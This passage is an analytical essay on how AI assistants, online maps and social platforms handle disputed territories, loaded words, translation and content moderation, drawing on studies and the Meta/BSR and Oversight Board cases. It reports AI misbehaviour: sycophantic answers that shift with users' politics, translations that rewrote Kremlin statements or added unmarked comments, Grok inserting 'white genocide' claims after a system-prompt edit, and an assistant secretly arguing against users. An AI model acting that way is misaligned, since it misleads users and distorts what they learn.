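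Online maps take the opposite approach and show different borders in different countries. Google Maps has drawn a solid line between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine for users in Russia, and a dashed one for most other people. Indian law forbids maps that contradict the government's borders, and Google has shown users in India all of Kashmir inside a solid Indian border. After President Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico in 2025, Google showed Americans "Gulf of America", Mexicans "Gulf of Mexico" and everyone else both names.

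Mapmakers who vary borders by the viewer's location, rather than language, are following the separate-answers rule, so a Ukrainian in Moscow sees Russia's version. They have some excuse, because local law may leave them little choice and a line on a map has no room for an explanation. An assistant usually has room to explain, so it can truthfully tell users in both Moscow and Kyiv that Russia controls Crimea and that most countries recognise it as part of Ukraine.

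### Do borders move with the language?

In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) wrote a multiple-choice question about each of 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list, such as whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco. They asked each question in English and in the claimants' languages, for a total of 726 questions in 49 languages.

For territories with a known controller, GPT-4 named the controlling country 76.9% of the time when the question was in that country's language, but only 63.2% of the time in the other claimants' languages. Li and colleagues express this as a relative gap:

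*gap = (76.9 − 63.2) / 63.2 ≈ 22%*

A gap of zero would mean that language made no difference on average. The gap fell to about 10% when GPT-4 was told to begin its answer with "As a UN peacekeeper".

The individual cases are less encouraging than the average. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 assigned Crimea to Russia when prompted in Russian and to Ukraine when prompted in Ukrainian. It assigned the Golan Heights to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, and Taiwan to the Republic of China, the island's own government, in both Chinese scripts. The peacekeeper prompt made the Crimea answers agree but made the answers about the other two territories disagree, which a developer who looked only at the improved average would miss.

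"A territory of" is also ambiguous. Israel controls the Golan Heights, but nearly every other country considers them Syrian, so the right answer depends on whether the phrase means control or recognized sovereignty. Some of the apparent changes in a model's position between languages may come from different interpretations of that phrase.

Newer models still change sides on some disputes when the language changes. Alali and colleagues put seven two-language disputes to seven models, including GPT-5, and the stance reversed between languages in 36.7% of cases (18 of 49). But all seven models backed Ukraine over the 2022 invasion in both Ukrainian and Russian, and no change of language or wording led any model to deny that Palestinians are oppressed. The test also included a disputed name. When asked directly whether "the Persian Gulf" is the correct term for the water between Iran and Arabia,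 eight of nine models said yes. The question doesn't mention "Arabian Gulf", the name Arab governments prefer, so its wording somewhat favors a yes.

Who built a model can matter more than the language of the question. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Kim and Kim (2025) gave five models 64 questions about four East Asian disputes, in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, and had people label the answers. One model came from Korea, one from China, one from Japan and two from the US. The Korean model backed Korea's claim to the Dokdo islets in 12 of 16 answers and Japan's in one. Models often favoured Korea when asked in Korean, but rarely favoured Japan when asked in Japanese. When asked in Japanese about the islets, the Chinese model backed Korea in three of four answers and Japan in none.

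These models were small or old even in 2025, and each question got only one answer, so the exact counts don't mean much. The results are still evidence against the idea that a model simply flatters whoever is asking.

Kim and Kim also asked 70 factual questions of the form "What is your country's name?", and the models mostly gave the answer that matched the language of the question. It is hardly bias to answer "Japan" when the question is in Japanese.

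People naturally use "Dokdo" when asking in Korean and "Takeshima" when asking in Japanese, so a difference between the answers could come from the name as well as the language. An auditor could check by asking the same question in English, once with each name.

### Who gets the credit

Disputed inventions are a useful comparison because they involve national pride but not war. In June 2026, Guey and colleagues asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages and collected 75,896 usable answers. They counted how often answers mentioned each claimant, not which claimant the answers favored.

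| Claimant | Invention | Named when asked in the claimant's associated language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Radio | 85% (Russian) | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Printing | 98% (Chinese) | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | 81% (Portuguese) | 66% |
| Meucci | Telephone | 89% (Italian) | 83% |
| Wright | Aeroplane | 99% (English) | 98% |

Overall, asking in a claimant's associated language raised the odds of a mention by 80%, so a claimant who would otherwise appear in half of the answers would appear in about 64%. Language made almost no difference to how often the Wrights or Newton were mentioned, because the models name them nearly every time in every language.

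Guey and colleagues found only weak support for the explanation that there is more Russian text about Popov. They used the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language as a rough measure of how much had been written, and adjusting for it barely changed the result. However, Wikipedia may be a poor stand-in for schoolbooks and news.

Only 4.6% of the models' answers about disputed inventions gave one inventor as settled fact, but for insulin the figure was 23.6%. When the question named no one, 11.2% of answers left out every rival, compared with 3.1% when it named two claimants. A user who already knows of a rival claimant, such as Popov, is therefore likely to get a fuller answer.

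The best way to make the answers consistent would be to mention both Popov and Marconi in every language, instead of mentioning Popov less often in Russian.

### Translating loaded words

An assistant is responsible for the words it chooses when it answers a question, but the words it translates belong to the speaker, and readers will judge the speaker by them. If a minister says "terrorists" and the English version has "militants", English readers will think the minister's language was more measured than it was. The BBC has long made this distinction. Under its guidelines, reporters were to avoid "terrorist" themselves but "not change the word terrorist when quoting someone else", according to The Times of Israel's *BBC to stop using the word ‘terror’ to describe attacks*.

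A mistranslation can harm either side. During the war in Gaza, the Google translation tool on X turned a Palestinian girl's "they are shooting at us" into "they beat us up". It also turned the Hebrew for "Gaza Envelope", the Israeli area next to Gaza, into "Gaza Strip" in a post by Benjamin Netanyahu, which made him seem to call for the colonisation of Gaza. These look like ordinary errors, but Israeli and Palestinian readers had no way to know that.

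Post-training can also distort a language model's translations. GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode Values* describes models that rewrote Kremlin statements to praise Ukraine's government and condemn Putin, or added unmarked comments of their own. A Ukrainian who read such a translation would learn less about Russia's intentions than from the original propaganda. Models sometimes refuse to translate a passage, which is frustrating, but the reader at least knows that something is missing.

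Translators disagree about their duties, and *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) describes several positions. Some translators aim to represent the original exactly. Others follow the client's instructions, even if that means changing the text. A third group sees translation as a way to challenge injustice, which could mean refusing the job. When two communities are in conflict, exact representation is the best default, because each needs to know what the other's leaders say. A client can still ask for a gentler version, as long as it isn't presented as a translation.

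*Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) tested three older models on politically sensitive texts in Hebrew and English, with terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria". ChatGPT-4 shifted texts to the left when translating from Hebrew into English and to the right when translating from English into Hebrew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 stayed closer to the source. ChatGPT-4 may have used the phrases most common in the language it was translating into. If so, its translations sounded more familiar to their new readers, which hid how much the two publics differed.

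Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) provide better, more recent evidence in *ETHICA-MT*. They built a test in six languages from situations where the rival duties conflict, and found that current models mostly default to faithful representation. They also point out that neither people nor software can easily score a translation's ethics, so how often models do this is hard to measure exactly.

A model can also serve some speakers worse without softening anything. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) had several small and mid-sized open models translate European Parliament speeches between 21 languages. Quality scores aren't comparable between language pairs, so they ranked the eight party groups within each of the 420 pairs, from 0 points for the lowest to 7 for the highest, and combined the rankings. The large parties of left and right ranked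 higher overall than outsider parties. Readers get a worse version of an outsider's speech even if the reason is that it's harder to translate.

A loaded word can affect which language a model chooses. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of an unnamed "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour". The sensible reply is to ask which language the user means, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so most often. Otherwise, the models often picked one without asking. For requests in Ukrainian, all eight tended to pick Russian. They did the same for requests in Armenian and Azerbaijani, although Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought two wars with each other. Russian was the most common choice overall, so these choices may reflect a pattern in the models' training text rather than a judgement about the war in Ukraine.

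The most literal word isn't always the most faithful to the speaker. Palestinian media use *shahid*, "martyr", for almost anyone Israeli forces kill, including small children. Israeli media use *mehablim*, "terrorists", even for Palestinians who attack soldiers. "Martyr" can make a grieving mother sound like a recruiter to an English reader, while "victim" removes the honour she intended. The best solution is usually to keep "martyr" and explain the usage in a marked note.

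### A style rule for the West Bank

A developer could give an assistant this rule:

1. In your own voice, say "the West Bank", or the equivalent in the user's language.
2. If the user calls it something else, connect the two names once and don't correct the user.
3. With any figure, say which area it covers.
4. In a translation, keep the speaker's name for the place.
5. In a summary, use your own name for the place and put the speaker's in quotation marks.

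"West Bank" is a reasonable default because most governments and news organisations use it and it describes a location. In Hebrew, though, "Judea and Samaria" is an everyday term, and the equivalent of "the West Bank" sounds left-wing to many Israelis. Giving both names once should help.

Suppose a user asks in Hebrew how many Israelis live in Judea and Samaria. A good answer would be:

More than 500,000 Israelis live in the West Bank, which Israel's government calls Judea and Samaria. That figure excludes East Jerusalem, which Israel captured in 1967 and where more than 200,000 other Israelis live. The UN counts East Jerusalem as part of the West Bank, but Israel does not.

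Someone who asks in Arabic about "settlers in the West Bank" should get the same two figures. If a user writes "occupied Palestine", the assistant may need to ask which area they mean, because some Palestinians have used the phrase for Israel itself.

Next, the user wants an English translation of an invented speech by an Israeli minister:

> "We will never leave Judea and Samaria, and we will hunt down every terrorist."

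The assistant should keep both of the minister's loaded terms and not replace them with "the West Bank" and "militants". Those words are closer to the assistant's own style, but the minister didn't use them. Likewise, if a Palestinian official replies in Arabic that *musta'mirun* burned the village's fields, the assistant should translate the word as "colonists". That is what it means, and the official could have chosen the usual word for "settlers".

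Finally, the user asks for a summary of both speeches:

> The minister, who called the West Bank "Judea and Samaria", said Israel would never leave it and promised to hunt down "every terrorist". The Palestinian official said "colonists" had burned the fields of a West Bank village.

The summary uses "said" for both speakers. Writing that the minister "said" and the official "claimed" would cast doubt only on the official. If investigators have established who burned the fields, the assistant should add that in its own voice, with the attackers as the subject of the sentence.

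## Handling requests to take one side

People often want an assistant to take their side, which can mean helping them argue a case, playing a partisan character for them to talk to, giving its own verdict, or agreeing with something they already believe.

For *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) collected 293 prompts about the war in Ukraine from public chat logs. Of these, 123 shared or asked for an opinion, 101 asked for information and 69 asked for help with writing, 44 of which favoured one side. Chalkidis doesn't treat the logs as representative of what people ask, but they show that requests for advocacy are a normal use of these systems.

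### Four requests

Suppose a Greek student and a Turkish student each ask for an op-ed on who has rights to the Aegean seabed. An even-handed assistant writes both, using each side's strongest real arguments. The Greek student can rely on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gives inhabited islands their own continental shelf. The Turkish student can reply that Türkiye never joined the convention, and that arbitrators in 1977 gave Britain's Channel Islands, which lie close to France, only a narrow belt of seabed. If the assistant ends one op-ed with a paragraph of counterarguments, it should end the other the same way.

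Some requests can't be fulfilled honestly. A Russian might ask for an article arguing that Ukraine staged the Bucha killings, which is false. The assistant can explain what Russian officials alleged and what the evidence shows, then offer to write an honest article in support of Russia's side, such as one against NATO's expansion. A Ukrainian might want an article that presents the "Ghost of Kyiv", a pilot who supposedly shot down dozens of Russian planes, as a real man. Ukraine's air force admitted in 2022 that he was a legend, so the assistant should handle this request the same way.

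The assistant has more latitude in role-play. A Turkish diplomat preparing for talks may want it to play a hard-line Greek negotiator. The character can be one-sided and repeat dubious claims that real negotiators make, because the diplomat knows it is a performance. If he steps out of the exercise to ask whether a claim is true, the assistant should drop the character and answer him. It should also make both sides' characters equally intelligent. A model that plays the Greek as a clever lawyer and the Turk as a thug is biased, even if each line sounds realistic. Characters whose views don't fit their group, such as a Russian nationalist who opposes the war, need particular care. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research in which models fell back on stereotypes when playing such characters.

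"Which side do you support?" is a different request, because the user wants the assistant's own judgement. Under the mixed rule, the assistant should still say who invaded whom but decline to say whose land it is in any deeper sense, and it should give people on both sides the same reply. It shouldn't claim to have no leanings, since Chupilkin found a lean towards Ukraine in every language he tested. It would be more honest to say that it doesn't give verdicts on such questions and that its answers may still lean towards one side.

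The last kind of request often looks like an ordinary question. After the fictional airstrike of 3 March, one user writes, "Our air force only killed fighters, didn't it?" Another writes, "They massacred 41 civilians, didn't they?" The assistant should give both users the same figures, including the monitor's. It can also acknowledge what each user has right, since some of the dead may have been fighters and the health authority did report 41 deaths.

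### Why advocacy can be neutral

An assistant that helps one side write an op-ed is still neutral if it would help the other side equally well, so its neutrality can't be judged from a single op-ed. Similarly, a debating coach who trains both teams equally well isn't taking a side, even though every speech she works on argues for one.

The main objection is that equal help doesn't have equal effects. A government can order thousands of articles while a village council orders one, and their readers never asked for advocacy. That is a good reason to limit mass production. But if the assistant refused everyone, the government would still have its speechwriters, and the village council might have nobody. Refusing only one side would be worse. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that developers could tilt political contests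 by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

Some models help one side more than the other. Abboud and colleagues gave models four tasks, including writing the strongest legal defence of the aggressor and arguing for the country under attack. The two Qwen models were least even-handed when arguing for the country under attack. Their answers differed by an average of 6.4 and 4.7 points when the countries swapped roles, on a scale from 0 (equal treatment) to 15. Mistral-Small-3.2 was least even-handed when defending the aggressor. Across all four tasks, the smaller Qwen model questioned whether the events could have happened for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of role-swapped pairs.

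### When the answer shifts with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adjust its answers to what the user seems to want. One likely cause is post-training that rewards answers people like, since people tend to like agreement. OpenAI's test of political bias includes a measure of sycophancy.

The experiments described here used only English, so language can't explain their results. Abboud and colleagues found that stating a nationality had little consistent effect on a model's legal analysis. Stating one's politics has a larger effect. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put short invented biographies before questions from election surveys, such as whether the US should give Israel military aid. Changing "liberal" to "conservative" in the biography moved the average answer on a five-point scale by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6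 Luna. For the open-weight models, which anyone can download, the average moved by 0.83 to 1.48 points. Race, gender, age and education made little difference.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effects of users' group identity and stated opinions separately. They asked 13 models to comment on news about American policy and scored each answer from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Llama-3.3-70B's answers differed by 10.3 points between users who stated right-wing and left-wing opinions, but by only 4.6 points between users described as members of right-wing and left-wing groups. Kimi-K2.5's answers differed by 15.8 points depending on the user's group, but moved away from the user's stated opinion. When a user from a conservative group expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi's answer still moved 6.9 points to the right.

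A model that treated nationality this way would serve dissenters especially badly, because even telling it their views might not help. However, the group descriptions in this experiment stated each group's politics, and the prompt told the model it was writing for that user, which more or less invited it to adapt. Nationality had only a small effect in Abboud's study, which is somewhat reassuring, though a legal classification leaves less room for flattery than a request for an opinion. None of these experiments combined a nationality with an opinion about that nation's war.

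Many assistants also remember users between conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that stored profiles were associated with more agreement with the user in several models, but user context did not increase agreement in GPT 5.1, so memory doesn't have to make an assistant more sycophantic.

A user's vocabulary reveals a lot about them, even without a profile. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models whether Britain should arm "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion", then whether it should arm "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation". Across ten topics, swapping loaded terms like these made open-weight models switch sides in 16.9% of pairs and closed models in 4.2%. The closed models varied widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while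 Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. Gaza produced the largest average shift of any topic. The two Ukraine questions aren't strictly synonymous, because "unprovoked" is a claim about the war, but they describe the same events, so the assistant should work out what the user is asking about and answer that.

Anger alone seems to matter less. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) found that GPT-4, now an old model, gave nearly identical answers on political topics whatever the emotional tone of the question. But angry people tend to use loaded words, and newer models still react to those.

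### Pressure from deployers and governments

A ministry or state broadcaster that builds an assistant may want it to take the official national position. Fu and colleagues tested something similar by giving five models a political persona in the system prompt. In three of the models, the persona explained 21 to 25% of the variation in political stance, more than the user's identity did. But it barely changed how far users could shift the model's stance. A patriotic persona would probably tilt an assistant's answers to everyone, though the assistant would still flatter users by moving toward their views.

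It is fine for an embassy chatbot to speak openly for its government, since users can discount what it says, but not for an assistant to promote one side while posing as neutral. Under an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, developers could give the model a specialised role but couldn't present it as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. OpenAI could cut off developers who broke its policies. This rule is hard to enforce because users usually can't see a developer's instructions. OpenAI also gives developers broad latitude because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose out in an open market, but that reasoning fails where the government decides which assistants people can use.

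Laws can put pressure on both sides' assistants. Russia punishes "false information" about its armed forces, and since March 2022 Ukraine's criminal code has punished people who justify or deny Russia's aggression. An assistant can more easily follow the Ukrainian law and stay accurate, because Russia did invade. But the law could still discourage a company from letting its assistant help users in Ukraine draft Russia's best case, even for a debate or a negotiation exercise.

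A law that requires silence is easier to handle honestly than one that requires a falsehood. If the law requires silence, the assistant can say that local law prevents it from answering, so the user at least knows to look elsewhere. If the law requires maps to show a particular border, the assistant can label the map as the government's version or decline to draw one. If a government insists that the assistant deny a documented massacre, the company should openly block the topic or leave the country.

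### Grok and South Africa

Owners can also change an assistant's politics. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including ones about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Three months earlier, a South African court had dismissed the idea as imaginary. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had promoted similar claims on social media.

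xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts, but it didn't name whoever had made the change. Musk's posts don't prove that he ordered it. Either way, one edit to a text file changed what Grok told people around the world, without any retraining.

Users noticed within hours because Grok raised the subject when they asked about other things. If the edit had affected only questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer. Publishing the prompt helps, but outsiders can't easily confirm that the published version is the one in use, and a published prompt wouldn't reveal a slant added in training. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits of chatbots' answers, which could catch a slant from either source because it would have to show up in those answers.

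### What one-sided answers do to opinion

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. AI also persuaded people to donate about 15p more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did.

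AI's advantage seems to come from how many claims it can make. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners mostly couldn't tell which claims were accurate. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

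Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did, though such advertisements are easier to beat than a champion debater. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

These experiments all start with a conversation about politics, which most people seldom have with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues therefore gave 3,160 American voters an assistant for everyday use. For some, the assistant secretly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The shift on a broader measure of attitudes was just large enough to detect. A single openly persuasive conversation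 moved support for the payment by 21 points.

The secret arguments were rare and short, and four in ten people in that group never saw basic income mentioned. But users whose conversations gave the assistant more chances to make the arguments saw more of them and were no more persuaded. The group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it, so an owner who added secret arguments could lose customers.

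### People living through a war

Neither Hackenburg's study nor Velez's shows what a slanted assistant would do in Kharkiv or Gaza. Only 0.7% of conversations on Velez's platform were about the war in Iran, but people under bombardment probably ask about their own war far more often. A slanted assistant would then have many more chances to persuade them, and they may have fewer other sources to check it against. However, they may be harder to persuade, because people tend to have much firmer views on an army that has shelled their street than most Americans have on basic income.

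The direction of the slant also matters. Velez's assistant always argued against what the user believed, whereas an assistant that follows a national line would mostly agree with its users. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which AI tried to challenge or support people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days but didn't make them more confident. However, Fu and colleagues cite research in which talking to AI inflated people's confidence in biased views, so it is too early to call agreement harmless.

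Both studies also measured support for policies, and Hackenburg's measured donations. Neither measured whether people came to believe a massacre was staged, or to hate the other side more. Researchers could hardly justify secretly giving slanted answers to people in a war zone to test this. They may have to wait until an owner or a government changes an assistant, then compare what its users believed before and after.

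## Deciding what to refuse and what to remove

An assistant should refuse some requests whichever side makes them, such as one for a leaflet urging people to burn down the next village. Writing that rule is much easier than applying it equally in two languages. Social media companies have been trying to do this for years, and outsiders have examined their record much more closely than assistants' refusals.

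### One rule, two error rates

Suppose a platform bans calls for violence and checks posts with a classifier, a program that sorts them into allowed and banned. Two communities each write 100,000 posts in their own language, and in each language 1,000 posts break the rule. The classifier wrongly flags 2% of allowed posts in language A and 0.5% in language B. It catches 90% of the violations in A and 50% in B.

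| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful posts removed (of 99,000) | 1,980 | 495 |
| Violations caught (of 1,000) | 900 | 500 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 500 |
| Share of removals that were correct | 31% | 50% |

Speakers of A lose four times as many lawful posts as speakers of B, while five times as many calls for violence stay up in B as in A. If most of those calls target speakers of A, the same people lose more lawful posts and get less protection from threats. Yet the platform could truthfully report that its classifier was right about 98% of posts in A and 99% in B.

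The number of removals doesn't show the problem either. Suppose the classifier worked equally well in both languages, wrongly flagging 1% of lawful posts and catching 90% of violations, but A had 3,000 violations. The platform would then remove 3,670 posts in A and 1,890 in B without treating either community worse. To tell the two situations apart, someone who knows each language has to check a random sample of posts, including ones the classifier didn't flag.

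The classifier typically gives each post a score, and the company chooses the score at which it acts. A higher threshold in A would leave more lawful posts up but miss more violations. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the company needs a better classifier or better reviewers.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into eleven days of fighting between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, called for an independent investigation, and Meta hired BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights.

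BSR's 2022 report found that Meta wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic and missed more violations in Hebrew. But Meta also left up some praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis, and wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts.

Much of the gap between Arabic and Hebrew moderation had mundane causes. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the fighting. Arabic varies a lot between countries, and Meta may have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Hebrew reviewers were likely to understand both the language and the context, because most Hebrew speakers live in Israel. The Arabic classifier was trained on reviewers' decisions, so it probably reproduced their mistakes.

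Meta's list of banned organisations would have treated the two communities unequally even if it had been enforced perfectly. Meta prohibited praise of "dangerous" organisations and based its list partly on the US government's terrorism lists, which focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas is on the list and also governed Gaza, so a Palestinian could break the rule by praising the local government, while Israelis could praise theirs freely. Civil society groups told BSR that the list also left out some violent Israeli extremists. BSR rightly adds that fairness doesn't require the list to include equal numbers of groups from each side.

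People also make mistakes when applying a list. A contractor's employee blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Palestinians were using the hashtag to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had entered a few days earlier.

BSR called the bias unintentional and found no sign that Meta's staff meant to harm either group. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the report but described Meta's censorship as "constant and deliberate". BSR's evidence can't fully settle this, because BSR relied heavily on data and interviews that Meta provided and had no figures for how many posts in each language broke the rules. But a company can no longer call an unequal effect unintentional if it knows about the effect and leaves it in place.

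### The cases Human Rights Watch collected

After war broke out in October 2023, Human Rights Watch asked the public in English, Arabic and Hebrew for examples of online censorship of any viewpoint. By 28 November it had 1,285 reports. Researchers excluded those with too little evidence, those unrelated to Israel or Palestine and any that might count as incitement. Of the 1,050 remaining cases, 1,049 involved support for Palestinians and one involved support for Israel.

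That ratio doesn't measure how unequally Meta treated the two sides, and Human Rights Watch warns against reading it that way. Human Rights Watch has accused Israel of apartheid, so pro-Palestinian users probably had more reason to expect its help and send it complaints. The researchers also had no count of the posts Meta left alone, so they couldn't calculate an error rate. Their conclusion that the censorship was "systemic and global" therefore goes further than their method allows.

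The individual cases are better evidence. Hundreds of people had comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now" removed as spam. Instagram cited nudity when it removed a photograph of a dead man holding his dead daughter, though both were clothed. It also removed a news report quoting Gaza's health ministry about an order to evacuate a children's hospital, presumably because Hamas runs the ministry. In over 300 cases, the user couldn't appeal.

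Most of these posts were in English, so a poor Arabic classifier can't be the main explanation. Meta had temporarily lowered the thresholds at which its automated systems acted, which catches more violations but also more lawful posts.

Governments can also make enforcement uneven. Israel's Cyber Unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, asks platforms to remove posts under the platforms' own rules, without a court order. According to media reports cited by Human Rights Watch, the unit sent 9,500 requests in about five weeks, nearly 60% of them to Meta, and platforms complied with 94%. Meta removes such posts worldwide and doesn't tell users that a government asked. If only one community has an office looking for the other's violations, platforms will enforce the rules mainly against the other community, even if every request is justified.

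### A word for the dead

Until 2024, Meta removed any post that used the Arabic word *shahid* ("martyr", which Meta spells "shaheed") for a person on its banned list. The company told the Oversight Board that the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase. Palestinians use it for people killed by Israeli forces, but it can also mean a soldier who died for his country or the victim of an accident, and it is also a given name.

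The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* points out that if a town names a road after someone on Meta's list and includes the honorific, a resident who complains about the road by name would break the rule. The Board told Meta to stop treating the word alone as a violation. Meta should remove a post that uses it for a listed person only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention or call to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has listed. Even then, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation should stay up.

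To see how people used the word after October 2023, the Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts, only two of which supported Hamas. The study supports the Board's position less than it seems to, because Meta had removed many of the posts most likely to praise Hamas before the researchers could see them. Nearly all the remaining posts were about ordinary casualties, whom the ban never covered, so the study gives little idea of what people mean when they call a listed person a *shahid*.

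A minority of the Board wanted to keep the ban or relax it less. Some of them argued that armed groups use the word to glorify killers, which can attract recruits. CyberWell, a group that tracks antisemitism online, also objected to the looser rule in *Shaheed*. The majority accepted that armed groups use the word this way but thought the ban's harm to everyone else's speech outweighed it.

Meta adopted the Board's rule in July 2024. According to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025), the Board's data team then found a 19.5% rise in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. News events may have caused some of that rise, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the extra posts praised killers.

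The Board also asked Meta to publish each classifier's precision and recall in a form comparable across languages. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules (31% in language A in the invented example), and recall is the share of violations the classifier catches (90%). In its *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* (2024), Meta declined to publish accuracy by language, or even the total number of names on its list. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, criticised Meta for keeping the list secret. Without figures for each language, outsiders can't check whether Meta treats Arabic and Hebrew speakers more equally than it did in 2021.

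### "From the river to the sea"

The slogan refers to the land between the River Jordan and the Mediterranean, which includes all of Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. Many Palestinians use it to call for freedom and equal rights. Many Jews hear it as a call to drive them out, especially since Hamas put the phrase in its 2017 charter and then carried out the attacks of 7 October 2023. The Israeli party Likud used similar words in its 1977 platform: "Between the Sea and the Jordan there will only be Israeli sovereignty."

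In *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024), the Oversight Board ruled on three items from Facebook. One, an image of watermelon slices spelling out the phrase, had about 8 million views and was reported by 937 people. The Board used six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN-backed test for incitement: the context, the speaker's position, the intent, the content and form, the reach, and the likelihood of harm. It decided all three should stay up because they expressed solidarity with Palestinians, called for no violence and didn't mention Hamas.

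A minority agreed about the three items but argued that, for future posts, Meta should presume the phrase glorifies Hamas unless the user clearly shows otherwise.

The two groups disagree about whom to protect when a slogan is ambiguous. If someone posts the slogan and nothing else, the majority's rule would leave it up even if a Jewish reader feels threatened, while the minority's would remove it even if the person posting is a peaceful protester. Protesters seldom add disclaimers to slogans, so the minority's rule would probably remove many harmless posts. Among posts containing the phrase, the Board's researchers found none that supported the 7 October attacks or called for killing Jews, but again they could see only what Meta had left up.

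The majority also said Meta shouldn't use the phrase even as a reason to review a post. This seems too strict, because the Board wants Meta to judge the slogan in context, and nobody can do that without looking at the post. The majority worried that Meta would leave the review to automated tools, which are bad at judging context.

### What Meta has changed

Meta (2025) says it has fully carried out 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations, including four it had completed by the time BSR reported. Since November 2024, it has sent Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to know the dialect, which addresses one of the causes BSR suspected. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but it hasn't published error rates from before and after the change.

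Meta also dropped a proposal to measure how much hateful content targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources, though the Oversight Board had urged it to go ahead. In 2021 Meta agreed to publish how many posts it removes under its own rules at governments' request, but it does not yet do so.

In January 2025, Meta stopped scanning automatically for less serious violations and now generally waits for users to report them. That should keep many lawful posts from being removed. But Meta still scans for terrorism, so the list of banned organisations is as important as before.

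### Blocking orders in India and Pakistan

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and attacked targets there on 7 May, and the two countries fought for four days. Krishnan (2025) reports in *Kashmir crisis sparks press crackdown in India* that the Indian government ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts. X blocked them for users in India but publicly disagreed with the order. It said that in most cases the government hadn't specified which posts broke the law, and that its local staff could be imprisoned if it refused.

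The order covered well-known Pakistani journalists, Indian outlets such as The Wire and Maktoob Media, and The Kashmiriyat, which covers Kashmir. *Mass Gagging*, published by Kashmir Times, reported that X had also withheld the account of the newspaper's managing editor. The order therefore cut off Indians from much of the Pakistani press, and Kashmiris, whose land both governments claim, from some of their own press.

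Pakistan also restricts the internet, and OONI's *Information Controls in India and Pakistan During the May 2025 Conflict* covers both countries. Pakistan had blocked X since February 2024 but restored access as the fighting began, perhaps because its government wanted Pakistanis to answer India there.

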